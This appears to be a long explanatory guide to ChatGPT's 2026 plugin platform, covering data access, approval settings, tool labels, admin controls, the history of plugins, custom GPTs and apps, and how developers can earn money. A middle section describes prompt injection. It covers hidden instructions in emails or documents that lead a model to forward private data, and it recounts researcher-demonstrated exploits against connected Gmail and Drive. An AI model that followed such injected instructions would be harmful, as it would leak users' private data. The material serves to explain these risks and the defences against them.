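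ChatGPT restricts which web addresses a panel can contact. But OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* warns developers that these restrictions don't cover requests made by a web page embedded in the panel. A user should therefore assume that a panel built around a company's existing editor can collect as much as the company's own website.

### What OpenAI keeps and trains on

OpenAI's policy on training depends mainly on the plan:

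| Plan | Does OpenAI train its models on information from apps? | What can an administrator see? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go, Plus and Pro | It may, if "Improve the model for everyone" is on | Personal accounts have no workspace administrator |
| Business | Not by default | App settings, but not automatically members' private chats |
| Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | Authorised administrators may be able to export chats and records of app use |

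Some sources have stricter rules. Google's services, for instance, have their own terms for how OpenAI can use connected data, and information from some apps is excluded from training even when the user's setting allows it.

What ChatGPT reads from an account becomes part of the conversation, which in a workspace follows the organisation's retention settings. OpenAI's page on app data doesn't give a retention period for personal plans. According to the same page, disconnecting an app doesn't delete existing chats, saved files or memories. Someone who wants to remove her medical or financial details therefore has to delete the chats, files and memories separately, and ask the plugin's developer to delete its copy.

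Information can also leave ChatGPT through a web search. If a user asks for a restaurant near tomorrow's meeting, ChatGPT could find the address in her calendar and include it in the search. OpenAI allows this unless the connected source restricts it.

For Enterprise and Edu customers, a record of app use can identify the employee and the app and include both the request and the response. OpenAI aims to make nearly all records available within 30 minutes and keeps the files for 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to download them. If an employee asks ChatGPT about a private email at work, an administrator may be able to read the answer.

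### When ChatGPT asks for approval

A user can decide how often ChatGPT should ask before it uses a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings:

| Setting | Before reading | Before making a change |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | May ask, or refuse, if the risk is higher |
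| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

"Allow low-risk actions" applies unless the user, the workspace or the app has a different setting. OpenAI considers an action riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and buying something.

But OpenAI doesn't promise a prompt before every such action. In the June whitepaper, it told business customers that ChatGPT requires confirmation before changing anything in an outside service. On the newer help page, it says only that higher-risk actions "may" require confirmation. A user who wants ChatGPT to ask before every change can choose "Allow read actions" or "Always ask".

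Some apps and accounts offer "Allow all actions", but it isn't available as a general default. Two accounts on the same service can have different settings, so someone could let ChatGPT edit her personal calendar without asking but require her approval for each change to her work calendar.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI made new connections to Health follow the user's general plugin setting by default. If she hasn't changed that setting, ChatGPT can use her health data when it seems relevant, without asking each time. It still treats some actions as sensitive, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data.

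OpenAI explained the change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen not to be asked each time. That is good evidence that most of them found the prompts unnecessary, but it doesn't show how many had thought about the risk. New users who want to be asked each time now have to find the setting and change it themselves.

Trading has the strictest approval rule. In August, OpenAI prohibited plugins from executing investment trades. By late November, it allowed certain plugins to do so for adults with US accounts, and its help page included support instructions for one from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The user has to confirm each trade separately on a screen that the financial company controls, even if they have saved a permission. A message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that the trade went through, so the user has to check the company's own receipt.

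### What the labels on a tool mean

To decide whether to ask, ChatGPT relies partly on three labels that the developer attaches to each tool. OpenAI's November documentation defines them as follows:

| Label | When the developer should set it to true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool can't change anything | Listing a team's projects |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can do something that is difficult or impossible to reverse | Permanently deleting a project |
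| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches the public internet or an open-ended range of outside parties | Searching the web |

A tool can have more than one of these labels. A web search changes nothing, but it reaches the public internet, so both `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` should be true.

Developers write the labels themselves, though OpenAI checks them when it reviews a plugin. If a developer labels a file-deletion tool as read-only and nobody notices, ChatGPT may run it without asking the user. OpenAI therefore tells developers that labels don't replace checks on the server.

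Even correct labels can leave out an important risk. Under the November definition, a tool that stays within one private account can set `openWorldHint` to false. A tool that searches a user's inbox could qualify, even though anyone who knows the user's address can put text there. The tool is also read-only, so its labels would make it look about as safe as a tool can be.

### What administrators can restrict

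Business workspaces start with apps switched on. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps switched on, and apps added later generally stay off until an administrator reviews them.

Administrators can let a plugin read information but not change it, if the app supports separate controls. They can also decide in advance whether ChatGPT enables all new actions a developer adds, enables only those that read data, or leaves them all off. Leaving them off is useful because a published plugin can gain tools without anyone reinstalling it.

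The whitepaper describes a more precise control that lets Enterprise customers limit what the model can put in a tool's fields. For example, a company could let ChatGPT send email only to addresses at the company's own domain. The model can't ignore this limit the way it can ignore an instruction in a skill, and the limit works even if an employee doesn't read an approval prompt carefully.

Some Enterprise workspaces can also block particular content, but the controls have gaps:

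- **Google Drive:** An administrator can block a whole shared drive, but not one folder or file.
- **Microsoft Teams:** She can block a team's channels, but the rule doesn't cover ordinary private chats.
- **Outlook:** She can exclude emails that carry a chosen sensitivity label, but ChatGPT doesn't separately check the labels inside attached files.

For a confidential folder in Drive, the safer approach is to move the files to a shared drive that the company has blocked.

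None of this helps if an employee connects her work email to a personal ChatGPT account. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to prevent that for a list of supported apps, including Gmail and Slack. The restriction applies only to new connections, so the company still has to find and remove existing ones.

### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. A stranger might send a user an email that looks like an invoice but also contains instructions for ChatGPT to forward her other messages. When she asks for a summary of her inbox, the model reads the stranger's instructions along with her request and may follow both.

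In 2023, security researchers argued that ChatGPT shouldn't automatically trust OpenAI's first plugins, because outside developers wrote them.

In June 2025, software developer Simon Willison described the combination of conditions that makes such an attack most dangerous, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises his argument that data theft becomes possible when an AI agent can read private data, comes across untrusted text and can send information out.

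Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. If the agent can't read private data, an attacker has nothing to steal. If it reads only trusted text, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the data can't reach the attacker.

Willison applied the argument to OpenAI's products at DevDay in October 2025, when OpenAI showed how developers could connect agents to different sources of data. He wrote in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) that people who did this would need to be very confident that attackers had no way to get the data out.

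The same reasoning applies to plugins. An email plugin alone can meet all three conditions, because an inbox contains private messages and text from strangers, and the plugin may be able to send mail. Two plugins can also meet the conditions together if, for example, one reads confidential files and the other reads comments from the public and posts replies. A reviewer who looked at each plugin separately could reasonably approve both.

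Labels can't fully solve this. Vaughan matches them to only two of the three conditions, and each label describes a single tool, but the danger comes from using several together.

OpenAI has added several defences. It trains its models to prioritise its own and developers' instructions over text in a document, and includes many artificial attacks in that training. ChatGPT blocks some untrusted links, and OpenAI monitors apps for unusual activity. The model never receives the tokens that give access to an account, which makes them much harder to steal. An attacker could still trick the model into misusing that access.

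OpenAI writes in the whitepaper that this training has measurably increased resistance to prompt injection. It doesn't give a rate there, so a company can't use the document to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Elevated Risk labels* that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risk from some features that use a network. It marks those features "Elevated risk" and doesn't cover them under its standard warranties. In its developer documentation, OpenAI tells plugin makers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers.

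People who expect to be targets can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), it disables certain tools that an attacker could use to extract data. This is more dependable than training the model to resist attacks, because a disabled tool can't be misused, but the user loses access to it too.

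### What researchers have found

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks can work against ChatGPT's connections to other services. At the 2025 Black Hat conference, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity and Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented an attack called AgentFlayer. A single malicious document could expose data from a user's connected Google Drive, according to Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT "0-Click" Connectors Vulnerability*. OpenAI later wrote in the whitepaper that its monitoring tools can mitigate such attacks.

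The next month, another security company, Radware, disclosed a flaw it called ShadowLeak. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* credits Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel with the discovery. An attacker could use an email to obtain information through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, if the user had connected a Gmail account. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI told Radware that it had fixed the flaw on 3 September, and the researchers found no evidence that attackers had used it.

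That September, Babo reported several more weaknesses to OpenAI under the name ZombieAgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub among the services whose data was at risk. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

Check Point, also a security company, found two more problems in 2026. The earlier one put a user's messages and uploaded files at risk, even without a connected account. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed it on 20 February and that there was no evidence of an attack.

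The later one, published in September, did reach connected accounts. Check Point found that different people's ChatGPT sessions could pass information to each other through a shared internal service. In its demonstration, described in eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question while secretly retrieving data from her Gmail. OpenAI has closed that path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

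Security researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals succeed. But an attacker doesn't need to get a malicious plugin into the directory. The researchers reached data in well-known services such as Gmail and Google Drive, so installing only plugins from familiar companies wouldn't have been enough to protect users.

In the September case, how much an attacker could take depended on what the victim's session could already access. A user can therefore limit the damage from an undiscovered weakness by disconnecting accounts she no longer uses. This matters even more for automations that start without her, since she may not be there to notice something odd.

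### A plugin that runs commands on servers

Termalin, a plugin by Sviatoslav Pavlov, shows how difficult approvals can be. According to its listing in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plugins*, it runs commands on a user's servers, which might host her company's website. She can ask ChatGPT to check disk space, restart a service, edit a configuration file or query a database.

If one tool can run any command, the developer has to label it as destructive. The label is the same whether the tool is checking disk space, which is harmless, or deleting files to free up space, which could take the website offline. ChatGPT would have to judge the risk from the command itself.

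If ChatGPT asks for approval every time, an engineer who approves 40 harmless checks in a morning may not read the 41st request closely. If she chooses "Allow all actions" where ChatGPT offers it, a mistaken command could run before she sees it. She also needs to understand a command to judge it, and someone who relies on ChatGPT to manage a server may not.

Termalin therefore has its own limits. For each connection, the user can choose full access, a list of permitted commands, or read-only access. If Termalin's software enforces these limits correctly, they protect the user better than a prompt does, because they still apply when the model misunderstands a request or an attacker misleads it.

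Read-only access has risks too. One of the listing's sample prompts asks ChatGPT to read a web server's error log and explain any errors. Such logs can contain text from strangers' requests to the website, so this routine task can expose the model to untrusted text. The same server may hold customer records or passwords. With full access, ChatGPT might be able to run a command that sends that data elsewhere, which would complete Willison's combination.

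A cautious user could give Termalin full access to a test server that she can easily rebuild, and allow only a few commands on the server that runs her website. Termalin also records every action, which would help her work out what went wrong. But the record can't restore a deleted database, so she should keep a backup that the plugin can't reach.

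## How does the platform differ from OpenAI's earlier plugins, GPTs and apps?

OpenAI launched the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and closed them about a year later in favour of custom GPTs. It now plans to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026 in favour of new plugins. These have the same purpose as the first ones, which is to let ChatGPT use services that OpenAI doesn't run, but they work differently.

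### The plugins of 2023

OpenAI announced the first plugins on 23 March 2023. At the time, ChatGPT answered mostly from what it had learned in training, so it couldn't check whether a hotel had a free room. A plugin from the travel company Expedia, one of OpenAI's first partners, let it search for real flights and hotels.

To build a plugin, a developer put two files on their own web server. The first was a manifest, `ai-plugin.json`, which gave the plugin's name, its sign-in method and a description for the model. The second described the service's API (the set of requests other software can send it) in a standard format called OpenAPI. When a user asked for a hotel in Lisbon, the model found the right request in the OpenAPI file and filled in the city and dates.

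In 2026, the model still fills in named fields, as it did with the old plugins. Those plugins used an OpenAPI file, which describes an interface that programmers use, whereas an MCP server offers tools that a developer has written for a model. The old plugins also had no screens of their own. Expedia's server, for example, returned data, and ChatGPT wrote the results into an ordinary answer with links.

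Only paying subscribers could use plugins. OpenAI opened them to everyone on the Plus plan in May 2023, with more than 70 available, and the store eventually held about 1,000. Users had to install a plugin from the store and then switch it on for a conversation, with a limit of three at a time. For example, ChatGPT couldn't use Expedia to answer a question about a hotel if the user had switched on three other plugins.

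Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, already had doubts about plugins that May. Raza Habib, then head of the software company Humanloop, attended a meeting with him and reported that plugins other than web browsing hadn't yet found a market. Altman suggested that many companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT when they really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

Sascha, a plugin developer, wrote in *Are Custom GPTs replacing Plugins?* that switching plugins on and off during a conversation felt cumbersome. He found custom GPTs much easier for people to discover and expected them to do nearly everything plugins could.

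Others disagreed. Gizmodo quoted one developer who thought plugins were better than custom GPTs and another who hoped OpenAI would keep them. It also reported that OpenAI had upset developers earlier in 2023 by adding PDF analysis to ChatGPT, which competed with products many of them had built.

The timing of the change also caused trouble, because for a while some users could find neither the plugin store nor the GPT marketplace that OpenAI's documentation said would replace it. In *Are plugins no longer available?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who built plugins for clients wished the old store would stay open until the new one was ready.

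People could start new conversations with plugins until 19 March 2024. OpenAI discontinued the plugins altogether that April.

### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023, at its first DevDay. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists what one can contain:

- instructions about its behaviour, tone and limits
- sample prompts, called conversation starters
- files to use as reference, called knowledge
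- built-in features, such as web search or image generation
- apps, which connect it to services through the user's own accounts
- actions, which connect it to an API that the builder has described.

A GPT can use apps or actions, but not both at once.

Most people could build a GPT without writing code. A teacher could upload her marking guide, write a page of instructions and send her students a link. Only actions needed technical work, and developers of the 2023 plugins had already done most of it. According to a migration guide by theluckystrike, these developers could paste the plugin's OpenAPI description into a GPT and keep the same server.

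For users, however, a plugin added a service to a conversation, whereas they opened a custom GPT to start a new one. GPTs don't use a user's saved memories, general instructions to ChatGPT or earlier conversations. That suits a marking assistant, which should treat every essay alike, but makes a GPT less useful for planning a holiday the user has already discussed in another chat. Users can type `@` to bring a GPT into a conversation on the web, but not in the mobile apps.

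OpenAI promised a GPT Store for November 2023 and then postponed it, saying only that unexpected things had kept it busy. BGR guessed that this referred to the board's brief removal of Altman that month. BGR also noted that OpenAI had paused new Plus subscriptions for lack of capacity, so many people with ideas for GPTs couldn't make them.

The store opened on 10 January 2024. People could search it, browse by category or see GPTs that OpenAI featured. OpenAI said that users had created more than 3 million GPTs. *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that, a few weeks later, the software company Originality.ai estimated that the store had about 159,000 active GPTs. The larger figure covers every GPT anyone had made, including private ones and those shared only by link, so the difference doesn't mean that people had abandoned the other 95%.

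OpenAI also promised to pay builders in the United States based on how much people used their GPTs, starting in the first quarter of 2024. In March, it announced a test with a small group of American builders. A few months later, a participant in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT Builder to be removed from Copilot Pro in July* had heard that the company was working on revenue sharing with "a few select people". There is no sign that the payments ever reached builders in general.

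That thread began because Microsoft was removing its tool for making GPTs from Copilot Pro, its AI subscription. One builder feared that OpenAI would drop its version next, while another believed the talk of revenue sharing meant it had a future. OpenAI opened custom GPTs to free users in May 2024 and kept them for more than two years after the thread.

Kyle Wiggers reported in TechCrunch in March 2024 that the GPT Store was already filling up with spam, including GPTs that imitated well-known characters and others that promised to get past software that detects AI-written text. OpenAI hasn't given spam or low use as its reason for retiring GPTs.

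### Apps from October 2025

OpenAI announced apps on 6 October 2025, along with the Apps SDK, a kit for building them. Expedia was again among the first partners, with Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Figma, Spotify and Zillow.

This time OpenAI used MCP, a standard that its competitor Anthropic had introduced in November 2024 and that OpenAI adopted the following spring. A company that had built a plugin in 2023 could keep its database and API, but it needed an MCP server between them and ChatGPT. It also had to design any cards or map it wanted to show in the conversation.

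Apps avoided two of the problems with the first plugins. Free users could try apps from the start, and users didn't have to choose three before a conversation. They could name an app in a message, or ChatGPT could suggest one.

Apps had no directory until December 2025, when OpenAI opened one and began accepting submissions from any developer. That month it also began calling its connectors "apps". Connectors had linked ChatGPT to services such as Google Drive since earlier that year, so anyone who had already connected Google Drive now had a Drive app without installing anything.

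OpenAI shut down its first plugins, but it kept apps and made them components of its new plugins in July 2026. It didn't describe this change as a response to weak results. Developers had complained about slow reviews and apps that ChatGPT rarely chose, but packaging apps inside plugins doesn't by itself fix either problem.

### Codex plugins and the shared directory

Codex plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2026, had a different origin. Programmers often want an AI agent to follow their team's way of working as well as use the team's services. A team could use a plugin to package its GitHub connection with instructions for checking a proposed change.

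On 9 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the App Directory with a Plugin Directory for both ChatGPT and Codex. This brought plugins, which package instructions with connections, to people who don't write software. THE Journal's *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) notes that some features still work in only one of the two products.

One developer complained on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT shares a single catalogue with Codex in VS Code, a code editor. Programmers probably have little use for restaurant bookings there, but separate catalogues would have made companies maintain two listings for the same service.

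### When custom GPTs will close

OpenAI began restricting custom GPTs before it announced their retirement. By 18 August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish new ones, even on a paid plan, according to OpenAI's help page as quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). They could still use their existing GPTs, and edit them if their plan allowed it.

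The notice to Enterprise administrators followed on 11 September. Several dates have since moved. The table compares the dates as of early December with the schedule that Pickaxe, a software vendor, copied from OpenAI in September and with a deferral date from October.

| Step | Earlier date | Date in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Migration tool due to start appearing for Enterprise | 17 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
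| No new GPTs in affected Enterprise workspaces | 25 September 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Standard retirement | 11 December 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| Retirement for FedRAMP workspaces and approved deferrals | 11 February 2027 | 28 February 2027 |

Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have the later retirement date and could still create GPTs as of late October. Other Enterprise customers need OpenAI's approval for a deferral.

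Some of OpenAI's help pages still gave the February 11 date in late October. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a Comms With AI guide for communications teams, gives the later date, based on a recheck of the timetable on December 4. OpenAI tells customers to follow the notice for their own account, which may have a different date.

OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* explains that a GPT's retirement schedule depends on where someone made it, not on who uses it. If a student with a free account uses a public GPT that a publisher made in its Enterprise workspace, the GPT follows the publisher's schedule. A deferral may keep it running until February, but Blanco (2026) adds in *Retiro de GPT personalizados* that a deferral alone doesn't let the publisher create new GPTs.

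After the retirement date, a GPT and its page will no longer open. Earlier conversations with it will stay in the user's history.

OpenAI presents the change as an improvement because plugins combine instructions with connected apps that supply the information a task needs. That is a fair description of the difference for a company whose GPT couldn't combine apps with actions, but it is less convincing for the teacher with the marking guide, whose GPT already had everything it needed.

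Google has made a similar decision about Gems, its customised assistants. Comms With AI reports that skills will replace them no sooner than 1 March 2027 for businesses and 1 June 2027 for education. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude now accept skill files too. A builder who left ChatGPT to avoid the change would therefore find much the same format elsewhere, and her instructions would probably be easier to move.

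That same week, on 11 December, OpenAI will also shut down several older models for developers, including `gpt-5` and `o3`. Blanco warns that moving a GPT to a plugin won't fix a company's own software that still calls one of those models.

### What moves to a plugin

A builder opens "My GPTs" and selects "Migrate to plugin", if the option has reached her account. Januschewsky worked through OpenAI's FAQ on 7 December and compared what ChatGPT transfers with what it leaves behind:

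| Part of the GPT | Does it move? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | Yes | They become a skill |
| Knowledge files | Yes | ChatGPT copies them into the plugin's reference files |
| Connected apps | Yes | The plugin includes them |
| Drafts and unpublished changes | No | The tool uses the last published version |
| Custom actions | No | The builder has to replace them |
| Chosen model | No | In Enterprise, the workspace's settings apply |
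| Sharing settings and public link | No | The plugin starts private |
| Conversations | No | They stay in ChatGPT's history |

A migrated GPT keeps running until the retirement date, but nobody can edit it. If the teacher has unpublished improvements to her instructions, she should publish them before she migrates. She can do this without making the GPT public.

Januschewsky found no explanation in the FAQ of what happens to a GPT's name, picture, conversation starters or switches for features such as web search. He recommends taking a screenshot of the settings first. He also advises builders to copy their instructions and files even if they plan to migrate, because OpenAI mentions no way to retrieve them after a GPT closes.

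In a workspace, a GPT's creator or an administrator can migrate it. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, only a workspace owner can get the full list of GPTs for migrating many at once. When a member leaves, ChatGPT transfers their GPTs to a workspace owner, who may then have to decide whether to migrate GPTs they have never used.

Migration can also change how the assistant behaves. A custom GPT's instructions apply throughout its conversations, but once they are in a skill, the model has to recognise that the skill is relevant. For example, a GPT for language learners might be required to always answer in simple French. After migration, if a learner types an English question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT might not use the plugin. The learner can select it with `@`, but the builder should test the plugin with and without `@` before telling learners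 to switch.

Memory may matter as well, because the GPT started each conversation fresh, while an ordinary chat can draw on what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The learner might like ChatGPT to take her earlier mistakes into account, but a company that uses a GPT to score job applications would have good reason to avoid using memory.

Standard chats can read a plugin's reference files, but they don't currently run its scripts. If a skill depends on a script to calculate a price, for example, the plugin may work in ChatGPT Work but fail in the Chat tab.

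### Replacing a custom action

Januschewsky describes a migrated GPT that has lost its actions as an assistant without hands. It may still have information about how a company handles orders, but it can't look up a specific order.

Suppose a garden centre has a GPT that checks stock. Its action contains an OpenAPI description of a request to the stock system that takes a product's name and returns how many are left. The migration tool moves the GPT's instructions about polite answers and delivery days, but not the action.

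If the stock system already has an app in ChatGPT, the owner can add it to the plugin. Otherwise a developer has to build an MCP server, but the stock system doesn't have to change. The developer might write one tool, `check_stock`, with a field for the product. When the model calls it, the server sends the old request to the stock system and passes back the number.

This is a small job for a developer if there is only one request, but it may be a bigger step for the owner. He may have set up the action years ago by pasting in a file, and now somebody has to run another server and keep it secure. If the stock system requires each employee to sign in, the new server has to support that too.

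The move from plugins to custom GPTs in 2024 was easier for developers because they could reuse a plugin's OpenAPI description. The 2026 change requires them to write a server. They can use the description as a guide, but the migration tool won't accept it in place of the server.

### What builders and users object to

The most visible complaint is about access. By 18 November, one thread about it on OpenAI's developer forum had 112 replies and more than 4,300 views.

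If a builder has shared a GPT by public link and replaces it with a plugin, the plugin starts private and the GPT's users don't receive it automatically. To share it with users outside her workspace, she may have to put it through public review.

Even sharing with colleagues hasn't always worked. The owner of one Business workspace reported that a migrated GPT was private and that plugin sharing was disabled for him. Another builder couldn't submit a migrated plugin because it had more than three sample prompts, which OpenAI had allowed in the original GPT.

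Others objected to the editing tools. One wrote that Plugin Creator had no way to delete a skill or a file, which made mistakes "effectively irreversible". Another said they had spent a month on migration work and could get no further.

These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. The loss of public links, however, follows from OpenAI's decision to make every migrated plugin private at first. One benefit is that a GPT with an old or careless public link won't expose a company's files again as a plugin.

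Users have less control than builders. A person who relies on someone else's GPT can't migrate it herself, and its creator may have lost interest. Her best option is to ask the creator about a replacement or build her own plugin for the same task. She can save useful answers from her conversations, but she may not be able to see the GPT's instructions.

OpenAI's repeated changes also raise the question of trust. A developer who followed each one could have written an OpenAPI description in 2023, turned it into a GPT's action in 2024 and built an MCP server for an app in 2025. She wouldn't have had to rebuild that app in July 2026, because OpenAI moved it into a plugin, but builders who stayed with custom GPTs now have a harder task.

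### The generations compared

The table describes how each generation worked for most of the time it was available. Codex plugins have a separate row because they introduced the package that ChatGPT later adopted.

| Generation | Technique | Interface | How people found it | Payment to developers | Use in other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins, 2023–24 | Manifest and OpenAPI description | Text and links in ChatGPT's answer | A store, then a choice of up to three per conversation | None from OpenAI | The API description was reusable |
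| Custom GPTs, from 2023 | Instructions and files, with optional apps or actions | A separate version of ChatGPT | GPT Store, links and `@` on the web | Promised by use; tested with a few US builders | Builders could copy the text and files, but not move the GPT itself |
| Apps, from 2025 | MCP server | Cards and full-screen views in a conversation | By name, suggestions, and a directory from December 2025 | Sales of physical goods | The server was reusable; some interface code was specific to ChatGPT |
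| Codex plugins, spring 2026 | Skills, MCP servers and apps in a package | Mainly text and files in Codex | A directory in Codex | No separate scheme | Skills and servers were reusable |
| Plugins, since July 2026 | The same kind of package, for ChatGPT and Codex | App views, plus extensions since September | Shared directory, suggestions and `@` | Sales of physical goods | An open package format since August, with gaps |

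Some features that look new in 2026 existed earlier under other names. The Google Drive link was first a connector, then an app, and then part of a plugin, but users have it for the same reason as before. Cards, maps and suggestions during a conversation date from 2025. When a simple GPT becomes a plugin, its instructions and files stay much the same but move to a different place.

The package itself is a larger change. A custom GPT could have instructions and a connection, but people had to open it as a separate assistant. People could use an app in an ordinary conversation, but its developer couldn't include skills with it. A plugin can include skills and be used in an ordinary conversation, and the same plugin can work in Codex. Since 23 September, OpenAI has also let people use plugins while talking to ChatGPT aloud.

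Sidebar views and event-triggered tasks are also new, with no equivalent in the 2023 plugins. If Expedia added a sidebar view, a traveller could open her bookings there before typing anything. If it also supported events, a flight cancellation could prompt ChatGPT to look for a replacement.

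## Can ChatGPT plugins compete with app stores, and how would developers earn money?

ChatGPT plugins can already do some of what an app store does, because people can find a service and start using it without leaving ChatGPT. They are much weaker as a way to sell software. As of November 2026, developers couldn't sell subscriptions through a plugin, and OpenAI hadn't published any plan to share revenue with developers in its directory.

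### The app-store argument

On the day of DevDay, TechCrunch argued in *OpenAI's latest features take direct aim at the app store model* that the announcements amounted to a plan to disrupt traditional app stores. Сизов's Ukrainian version of the article describes how ChatGPT would notice that a service could help with what the user is doing and suggest it. The user would then connect the service and use it in ChatGPT, where AI agents could also find and use software. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI wanted to reposition ChatGPT as an app store for AI.

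Suppose someone is discussing a new kitchen with ChatGPT. To use a design app on her phone, she would have to find it in an app store, install it, create an account and type in her measurements again. With a plugin, ChatGPT could suggest the design service and pass on the measurements she has already given.

There is little evidence yet that the suggestions work well. OpenAI hasn't published how often people accept them, and one developer found that ChatGPT rarely chose his travel app unless he named it.

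Connecting is quick if she already has an account with the service. Otherwise, she may still have to create one, although OpenAI's new sign-in option can shorten this for some services.

The last step, working without leaving ChatGPT, is the most convincing. People can already draw on a tldraw board or edit a photo with Adobe's tools there. But they usually have to go to the company's website to buy anything, and some plugins don't run on every device. An app that records a runner's route while the phone is locked would probably still have to be an ordinary app.

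Miller (2026), in *There's an AI app store waiting to happen*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Apple in 2007. Apple launched the first iPhone without an app store because it expected to write the useful software itself. Others later persuaded Steve Jobs that no single company could. Eleven days after DevDay, Miller thought the AI companies hadn't yet worked out their equivalent. His comparison is a good argument for letting outside developers in, but Apple's store also gave developers a way to charge for their software, which ChatGPT's directory doesn't.

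### Dependence on Apple and Google

People get the ChatGPT mobile app from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and Apple or Google manages any ChatGPT subscription they buy in the app. OpenAI is therefore trying to compete with two companies that distribute its app and handle some of its sales.

It can avoid them on the web and on computers. OpenAI at first sold Pro 500, its $500-a-month plan, only through the web.

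The stores may also affect what plugins can sell. Apple has long treated physical and digital goods differently, often requiring apps to use its payment system for digital ones. If plugins could sell subscriptions inside the iPhone app, OpenAI would have to work out whether Apple's payment rules applied. This may be one reason OpenAI allows only physical goods, but it hasn't explained the restriction.

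OpenAI's relationship with Apple is also strained. *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026) cites a report by the news site Storyboard18 that OpenAI had asked an outside law firm about its options against Apple. OpenAI had reportedly expected their partnership to bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions and was unhappy with the results. The dispute isn't about plugins, but it doesn't help a project that needs Apple's cooperation on phones.

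### Selling physical goods

A shop can use its plugin to sell a backpack or a pair of shoes. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* describes three ways to take payment:

| Method | Where the customer pays | Who can offer it |
|---|---|---|
| External checkout | On the shop's own website or app | Any approved plugin that sells eligible physical goods |
| Saved payment method | In ChatGPT, with a card she has already saved with the shop | Developers who build this option into their plugin's interface |
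| ChatGPT payment sheet | In ChatGPT, with a saved or new payment method | Selected marketplaces, in a private beta |

OpenAI recommends external checkout for most developers. The shop handles payment, tax, delivery and refunds, and the customer can then return to ChatGPT to track the order. Setup costs little for a shop that already sells online, but some customers may give up when they have to move to another site.

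With the payment sheet, the customer doesn't have to leave. In OpenAI's example, she buys a canvas backpack:

1. The shop's MCP server prepares the order. The backpack costs $30, with $3 tax and $5.50 for shipping, so the total is $38.50.
2. The plugin displays the order, and she chooses to buy.
3. The plugin calls `requestCheckout`, and ChatGPT opens the payment sheet.
4. She selects a card. ChatGPT sends the server a token that represents it, through a tool called `complete_checkout`.
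5. The shop charges the card through its payment company and returns a confirmation.

Most shops never receive the card number. A shop with the highest level of card-security certification can ask for the full details instead.

When someone searches for a product in ChatGPT, OpenAI can also show an "Open" button beside an approved seller's name that opens the seller's plugin for checkout. This could bring in customers who weren't looking for a plugin, but sellers have to apply for access.

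Not all physical goods qualify. OpenAI bans plugins from selling prescription drugs, tobacco, weapons and several other kinds of product.

### Selling digital services

A language school that charges $10 a month for online lessons has a harder time selling subscriptions through a plugin. Its subscribers can sign in through the plugin and use everything they have paid for. If a learner with a free account asks for a paid feature, the plugin can explain that she needs a different plan and link to a page that describes it. Under OpenAI's rules, it can't link to a page where she can pay, show her a list of plans or encourage her to upgrade.

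The school can't get around this by selling credits or a single lesson. It also can't charge people extra for using the service through ChatGPT, or give them a worse version of a feature than it offers on its website.

Developers had asked about these limits on OpenAI's forum. In *ChatGPT App Monetization (Apps SDK)*, one wanted to give users a fixed number of actions a day, then send them to a website to buy more and bring them back. The current rules forbid the link to the purchase page. In *Was anybody working on a services app?*, a developer whose company sells digital services was "a bit baffled" by the restriction.

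OpenAI's rules also leave it unclear whether apps can sell some services. They allow commerce "only for physical goods", yet Expedia and Booking.com, which sell hotel bookings, were among OpenAI's first app partners. A travel developer asked in *Clarity On Monetization Policy* whether an app could link to a visa service that charges a fee. Read literally, the rules don't allow it, but it would be safer to ask OpenAI before building the plugin.

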